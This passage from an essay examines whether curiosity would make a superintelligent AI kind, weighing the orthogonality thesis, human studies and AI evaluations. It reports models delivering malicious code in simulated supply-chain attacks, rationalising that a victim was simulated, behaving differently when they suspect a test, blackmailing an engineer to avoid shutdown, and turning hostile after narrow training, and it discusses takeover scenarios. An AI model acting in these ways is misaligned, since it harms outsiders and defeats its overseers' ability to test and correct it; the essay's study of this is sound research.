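The model's reasoning was also biased. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues think a drive to complete tasks probably does, though their evidence is indirect. Most of Milgram's fully obedient volunteers likewise said afterwards that the learner wasn't really being harmed.

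This supports part of the case for truth-seeking AI, because a more truth-seeking model would have been less likely to reason its way to the false belief that the maintainer was simulated. But a true belief would only help if the model acted on it.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 8%. Among later Claude models, the rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked more often than its predecessors.

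Both trends are hard to interpret. The later Claude models suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct, so they may behave worse when they don't suspect a test. Anthropic found that biased reasoning has become less common across its models and thinks better training is the likely reason. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and might have acted differently if it had thought they were real.

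Some of the low rates may also come from a lack of skill. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 held back, they mostly cited practical obstacles, while the later Claude models mostly reasoned that attacking was harmful or out of bounds. A model that holds back because of practical obstacles will become more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

### Training that changed conduct

Changes in training have improved behaviour more clearly than gains in capability have. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. In tests, the model acted as an agent in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. It misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

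Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more examples. Training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text, although these conversations looked much less like the tests. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct, so it had probably learned more than how to pass one kind of test.

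Ethics professors also spend their careers discussing other people's dilemmas, without clearly behaving better for it. One difference is that the researchers chose which advice the model learned from. They had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, barely lower than with no training. The improvement therefore came from good answers, based on values Anthropic had already chosen, rather than from practice at discussing ethics in general.

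Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited range of situations and that they mostly used small and medium-sized models.

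Narrow training can also make conduct worse. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to coding requests with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. On a selection of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never did. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

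The effect disappeared when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code to teach a class on security. The code was the same in both versions, so the model had the same opportunity to learn how insecure programs work. The apparent purpose of the code made the difference, which is fairly direct evidence that what a model learns about conduct doesn't depend only on the facts or skills in its training.

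Emergent misalignment also depends on the model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that some questions produced much worse answers than others. The model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped to predict how badly the model would answer that question afterwards.

### Testing curiosity alone

None of these studies varied curiosity while holding values training fixed. Li and Shirado varied how much models reasoned, and Kutasov and colleagues varied the values that models learned. Pathak and colleagues varied curiosity, but in simple game-playing agents that had no values training and could not hurt real people.

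To test directly whether curiosity makes an AI kinder, researchers could give two copies of the same language model the same values training and reward only one for learning new things. The other should get an equally large reward for something unrelated, such as writing concisely, because any extra training might change conduct. Researchers could then put both copies in simulated situations where learning something useless would require deceiving or hurting someone. If the curious copy deceived or hurt people less often than the other, that would be good evidence that curiosity makes an AI kinder.

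The researchers would also need to repeat the test with the training in a different order. In emergent misalignment, later, narrow training can undo good behaviour a model learned earlier, so a curiosity reward might do harm if it comes after values training but not before.

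## What the human evidence can and cannot show about AI

Until someone runs that experiment, the case for a kind, curious AI depends on argument and on analogy with people. Musk's argument has roughly four steps:

1. The AI values information for its own sake.
2. People are an unusually rich source of information.
3. The AI will therefore keep people in existence.
4. It will therefore treat them well.

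Each step depends on the one before. Someone who thinks each of the four steps is 80% likely, given the earlier ones, should put the probability of all four at about 41% (0.8⁴). People might still do well if a step fails, for example because developers also train the AI to care about them, but curiosity would not be the reason.

### Whether the AI would be curious

An AI needs to learn things to achieve almost anything, so it may seem that any intelligent AI would be curious. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Animals evolved a feeling of curiosity because knowledge often turns out to be useful in ways they can't foresee. An AI could get the same benefit by calculating what a piece of information is worth. The standard formula is

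$$\text{value of information} = E\big[\max_a u(a,x)\big] - \max_a E\big[u(a,x)\big]$$

Here x is the unknown fact, a is the action the agent chooses, u is how good the outcome is for the agent, and E is an average over the possible values of x. The first term is how well the agent can expect to do if it learns x before choosing, and the second is how well it can expect to do if it doesn't.

Suppose an AI notices a discoloured patch of ground with a 1% chance of having something worth 1,000 underneath, and digging costs 20. Digging without more information would lose 10 on average, so the AI would leave the patch alone. If a scan could reveal what was there, the AI would dig only if it showed the valuable object, gaining 980 one time in a hundred, or 9.8 on average. The AI would therefore pay up to 9.8 for the scan, even if it took no pleasure in discovery.

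Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely work this way. If they are right, people have reason to worry, because the formula gives a question zero value when no answer to it would change what the agent does. An AI that studied people only for practical reasons would stop studying them once it knew enough to achieve its goals.

Developers could try to make an AI value knowledge for its own sake by rewarding curious behaviour. In his reply to xAI on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objects that many different motives can produce the same behaviour. An AI that finds lost Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune may look curious, but it may have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest to achieve if the solar system were empty. Another AI might be curious only about things that already exist, and might forbid people to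 have children because children would make the world more complicated. These examples are far-fetched, but game-playing agents have already got stuck watching television static, which their designers did not intend either.

Musk prefers curiosity to explicit moral training partly because he thinks an AI that has learned what is good can easily flip to the opposite. Alexander replied in 2023 that there was little evidence of such flips, and that a curious AI could just as well flip into one that preferred boring things. The first point now looks weaker, since training on insecure code has turned a well-behaved model hostile, but the second still seems right.

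### Whether people are the best thing to study

An AI powerful enough to decide what happens to the Earth would compare people with everything else it could make from the same matter and energy. It would therefore not be enough for people to be more interesting than moon rocks, as they surely are.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* with an AI that loves symmetry. It might not protect us, even though human bodies are fairly symmetrical and people make a lot of car wheels, because it could rearrange our atoms into something far more symmetrical. They argue that the same applies to truth, because the people alive today would be very unlikely to score highest for the resources they use, whatever exact measure of truth or interest an AI used. Alexander suggests that simulated humans, intelligent lizard-people or random noise might score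 higher.

An AI interested in people might also need to study only a small fraction of them. To estimate what share of humanity would return a lost wallet, it could sample 1,000 people at random and be accurate to within about 3 percentage points. A sample of 10,000 would narrow that to about 1 point, so studying the other eight billion would improve the estimate very little.

Sampling can't answer every question, though. There is only one human history, and a historian of Venice would not be satisfied with a sample of Italian towns. Musk's idea that an AI would foster humanity to see what becomes of it is strongest for questions about that history. An AI that didn't know what it would want to study later would also have reason not to destroy something it couldn't rebuild. But it might consider detailed scans or frozen DNA a sufficient backup. It would also have to be curious about our history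 in particular, not just intelligent life in general, and a developer could not guarantee that by rewarding curiosity.

### Keeping people and treating them well

Even if the AI kept people, it might not treat them well. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to how humans treat chickens. Hens are our cheapest source of eggs, so we keep enormous numbers of them, often in awful conditions. We have also bred meat chickens with breasts so large that some can't walk. The people who now press farms to treat chickens better do so because they care about chickens, which is different from wanting eggs.

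Information differs from eggs in a way that supports Musk's argument. Frightened or captive people behave unnaturally, so an AI that wanted to know how people normally live would have a reason to leave them alone, as a biologist watching wild apes keeps her distance. But other questions can't be studied unless people suffer, such as how they behave in a famine. An AI that had already observed a million contented people might also learn more from observing a miserable person than another contented one.

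Alexander points out that scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy rats to see what would happen. Once they had their answer, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. He imagines an AI that lets half of humanity flourish and makes the other half suffer as a control group. If an AI followed orders, its owner could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it began cutting people open, but an AI that cared only about learning would have no reason to stop.

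The argument fails most clearly at its last step. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI would look after us only if it had some concern for us. Curiosity might give it a reason to keep some people for a while, but how well it treated them would depend on its other goals.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the standard statement of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any final goal could in principle go with almost any level of intelligence. Bostrom describes the two as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

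Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally, and defends a narrower version that excludes goals that are too complex or that refer to the agent's own intelligence. Anyone who denies this version must believe that there is some goal that no training could give a highly capable agent, and that a human society couldn't build a highly capable agent with that goal even with a million years, vast resources and every incentive to succeed. Both claims seem very unlikely.

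Correlations in human populations can neither prove nor refute a claim about which agents are possible. A correlation of 0.9 between intelligence and kindness would still leave a cruel genius possible, and a correlation of zero would show only that the two vary independently within one species. Bostrom observes that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Armstrong notes that the ethics of great scientists ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to Shirō Ishii, who led Japan's germ-warfare experiments on prisoners. That range is wide by human standards, but it includes no one whose only goal was something like counting grains of sand.

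The thesis also doesn't establish how likely a dangerous AI is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes some writers for showing that an unfriendly AI is possible and then assuming that it is likely. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* separates the basic claim, that such agents can exist, from a strong form, which holds that making an intelligent agent pursue a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Human evidence could give some indication of which combinations of intelligence and goals are likely, at least for AIs that resemble us.

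### Critics who think knowledge changes goals

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses human evidence in this way. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips but thinks this would take some effort to bring about. He argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and that it helped to end slavery and emancipate women. He therefore replaces the orthogonality thesis with what he jokingly calls the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

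A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two measures, if we draw them as arrows in a space with one dimension for each person's difference from the average. A correlation of zero puts the arrows at 90 degrees, which makes them orthogonal. The Swedish link between ability and giving (0.19) corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees, and the link between openness and prosocial choices (0.07) to about 86 degrees. So in people, both pairs are close to orthogonal, but not quite.

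Aaronson also calls the Second World War a test of the thesis. He argues that the more moral side won partly because it attracted cleverer people. This is weak evidence. Germany drove out its Jewish scientists, so many of them didn't choose a side on moral grounds, and Stalin's Soviet Union did much of the Allied fighting. Aaronson considers most Nazi academics second-rate, with a few exceptions like Werner Heisenberg, but the physicist Philipp Lenard was a committed Nazi with a Nobel Prize. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Aaronson wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as they did and should update his views, though he was also about to debate orthogonality with Soares.

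Some philosophers argue that a superintelligence would excel at moral reasoning because it would excel at all reasoning. The philosopher Leonard Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that an AI could write the best ethics papers in the world without caring about ethics. If it wanted only paperclips, it would have no reason to change its goal, because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips.

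Dung also considers a more ambitious argument by Olle Häggström that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally if there are objective moral truths, it could know them, and anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41% towards the link between judgement and motivation. But Dung points out that this link is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. It does not rule out an AI that calls killing wrong and then kills everyone, because philosophers who accept the link would say that such an AI had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

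Dung suggests that intelligence and goals might be independent in AI even if they aren't in humans. People reflect on their goals and change them, whereas designers can train a program to maximise almost any reward, even a meaningless one such as points for moving a game character in circles. If so, even a strong link between intelligence and kindness in humans would not carry over to AI. Dung leaves open whether designers could use just any reward to train an AI that does well at a wide range of real-world tasks.

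Other critics think knowledge changes goals, but not necessarily for the better. Jessica Taylor argues in *The Obliqueness Thesis* that an agent defines its goals in terms of what it thinks exists, so its goals shift as its understanding grows. Someone who wants above all to protect free will may study physics and no longer know what to protect. But Taylor does not expect all intelligent agents to end up with the same goals, let alone kind ones.

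*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, predicts that competition will favour AIs that value intelligence itself over AIs that stick to trivial goals like paperclips. If so, powerful AIs may well have something like an epistemic drive, contrary to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect. But the essay states that "no love for humans follows".

### Values that evolved with knowledge

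The most detailed recent criticism is *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), by the Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen. He argues that knowledge and values evolved together, because animals learn what they need to survive. An animal's distaste for a bitter berry, for example, is also a prediction that the berry may be poisonous.

He thinks any real intelligence needs values to decide what to ignore. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, far too many to check. An agent with a single goal and no other sense of what was relevant would face the same problem in everything it did. In his view, language models avoid this problem by learning from human text what people consider relevant, and so they absorb human values along with human knowledge.

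This is a good argument that an intelligent agent needs some way to ignore most possibilities, but not that it must care about people to do so. Chess programs learn which moves are worth examining and beat every human player without caring about anyone. Knowledge and values also evolved together in wolves, but wolves still kill deer. Heylighen himself writes that natural selection promotes selfishness, and he finds AI reassuring partly because it did not evolve to compete for food, mates or status.

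### What every person in the studies had in common

Research on differences between people can't show the importance of anything that all the participants share. Similarly, investigators who compared a thousand house fires might learn a lot about candles and faulty wiring, but nothing about oxygen, because it was present at every fire.

Nearly everyone in these studies could feel sympathy, guilt and shame. Other people had raised them and could punish them, and they depended on others for food, work and company. Bostrom notes that even an intelligent alien might feel loyalty to its group or concern for its reputation if its ancestors had lived together, but an AI need not have any such feelings. Comparing twins removes the differences between families but not the effect of being raised in one.

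The participants also covered a narrow range of abilities and motives. Children grow about 6 centimetres a year in middle childhood, but a ten-year-old of 138 centimetres who kept growing at that rate would be more than three metres tall at forty. Likewise, extrapolating from a correlation of 0.2 between ability and generosity would imply that an agent 50 standard deviations above the human average in ability was 10 above it in generosity, which nobody should believe. Even very curious people get hungry, fall in love and worry about their children, so we can't learn from them what an agent would do if curiosity were its only motive.

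Finally, the studies mostly measured small acts by people with little power, such as giving away a few dollars or skipping meat at lunch. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines whether AI agents would seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. It finds some truth in this idea, though often one can't say which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The idea is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. A selfish person who needs his neighbours may behave like a kind one for decades, and we would see the difference only if he stopped needing them. Some rulers have had that much power over others, but we have no questionnaire data on their curiosity.

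### When curiosity helps only those who already care

Even if an experiment proved that curiosity makes people kinder, the result might not apply to AI. Suppose that curious people ask about a neighbour's troubles 60% of the time and incurious people 20% of the time. Suppose also that 90% of people care somewhat about others and help half the time once they know about a problem, while the other 10% never help.

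| Kind of agent | Incurious | Curious |
|---|---|---|
| Has some concern for others | helps 10% of the time | helps 30% |
| Has no concern for others | never helps | never helps |
| Exploits half of the weaknesses it discovers | does harm 10% of the time | does harm 30% |
| Average person (90% with concern, 10% without) | helps 9% of the time | helps 27% |

A researcher would find that curious people help three times as often as incurious people. If half the population were curious, the correlation between curiosity and helping would be about 0.23, higher than most correlations in real studies of kindness. An experiment that raised the curiosity of randomly chosen people would confirm that curiosity caused the difference. These findings would be correct, but they would not apply to an AI without concern for others. In an agent that exploits people, the same curiosity would triple the harm.

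Real people may well resemble this example. Learning about harm changes some people's choices but not others', and some clinical studies suggest that intelligence makes psychopathic people more violent. Researchers could test this by measuring whether curiosity still predicts kindness among people with very little concern for others. We would learn more about AI from that result than from another study of average students, though even these people would have much in common with everyone else.

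### What a language model might inherit

The best reason to expect human findings to apply to AI is that language models learn from human writing. Bostrom suggested that an AI copied from a human brain might inherit the person's motives, even if someone later made it much more intelligent. A language model is not such a copy, but to predict what people write, it has to learn a lot about which traits go together in people. If curious people in its training text are usually warm, training it to be more curious might also make it warmer. In emergent misalignment, narrow training also changes unrelated behaviour, which makes this idea more credible.

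Heylighen says that a language model asked to complete the phrase "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose something like "morally wrong", because people rarely write anything else. He concludes that models give ethical answers by default. However, human writing also includes war propaganda, crime novels and fraudsters' emails, and a model that predicts text well must be able to continue those too. Completing a sentence about killing is also much easier than acting well during a long task. Claude Mythos 5 often said that an attack would harm a real person and then carried it out.

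The traits a model learns would also depend on which traits go together in text, and these may differ from the ones that go together in people. Fiction has many kind, curious children, but it also has Faust and Frankenstein, whose pursuit of knowledge harms others. Researchers could measure how often books describe curious characters as kind, and this might predict a model's behaviour better than any personality questionnaire.

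If curiosity and kindness were linked in text as weakly as openness and prosocial choices are in people, making the model three standard deviations more curious would make it only about 0.2 standard deviations kinder (3 × 0.07). Inheriting an ordinary level of human concern for others would be much more valuable. The model could inherit that concern, but it would come from the text rather than from curiosity, and later training could weaken it.

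### A test that could separate the explanations

Comparing a curious copy of one model with an incurious copy could show whether curiosity changes its conduct, but not why. To find out why, researchers could repeat the comparison with pairs of models trained in different ways. Some pairs could learn from ordinary human text, and others mostly in simulated worlds with other agents they could help or hurt. Only some of the pairs in simulated worlds would also be trained to care about those agents. The table shows how the curious copy should behave compared with the incurious one under each of three explanations.

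| Training of both copies | Curiosity is enough | Curiosity helps only agents that care | Models inherit the link from human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text and training to care about others | kinder | kinder | kinder |
| Little human text, but training to care about others | kinder | kinder | no change |
| Little human text and no training to care about others | kinder | no change | no change |

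Musk's argument holds only if the curious copy is kinder in the last row. If it were kinder only in the first row, that would be encouraging for today's language models but would give no reason to rely on curiosity in an AI that learned in some other way.

Researchers should also vary the situations in the test. In some, the curious copy could have nothing more to learn from a person, or could have an easier way to get the same information. In others, the person could be unable to retaliate. If the copy treated people well only while it could learn from them, it would have shown interest in them but not kindness.

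The researchers would need about 435 trials per copy to have a good chance of detecting a drop in harmful acts from 10% to 5%. But even thousands of trials with one pair of copies would show little about curiosity in general, because random differences in training can also make two models behave differently. The researchers would need to train many pairs, which is affordable for small models but very expensive for the largest ones. They would also have to check whether the models treated the trials as a test.

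If small curious models readily hurt others to learn useless facts, that would be a strong reason not to rely on curiosity to make larger ones kind. If they didn't, researchers would still need to repeat the test as models became more capable, since a small model may leave people alone only because it hasn't worked out what it could learn by hurting them.
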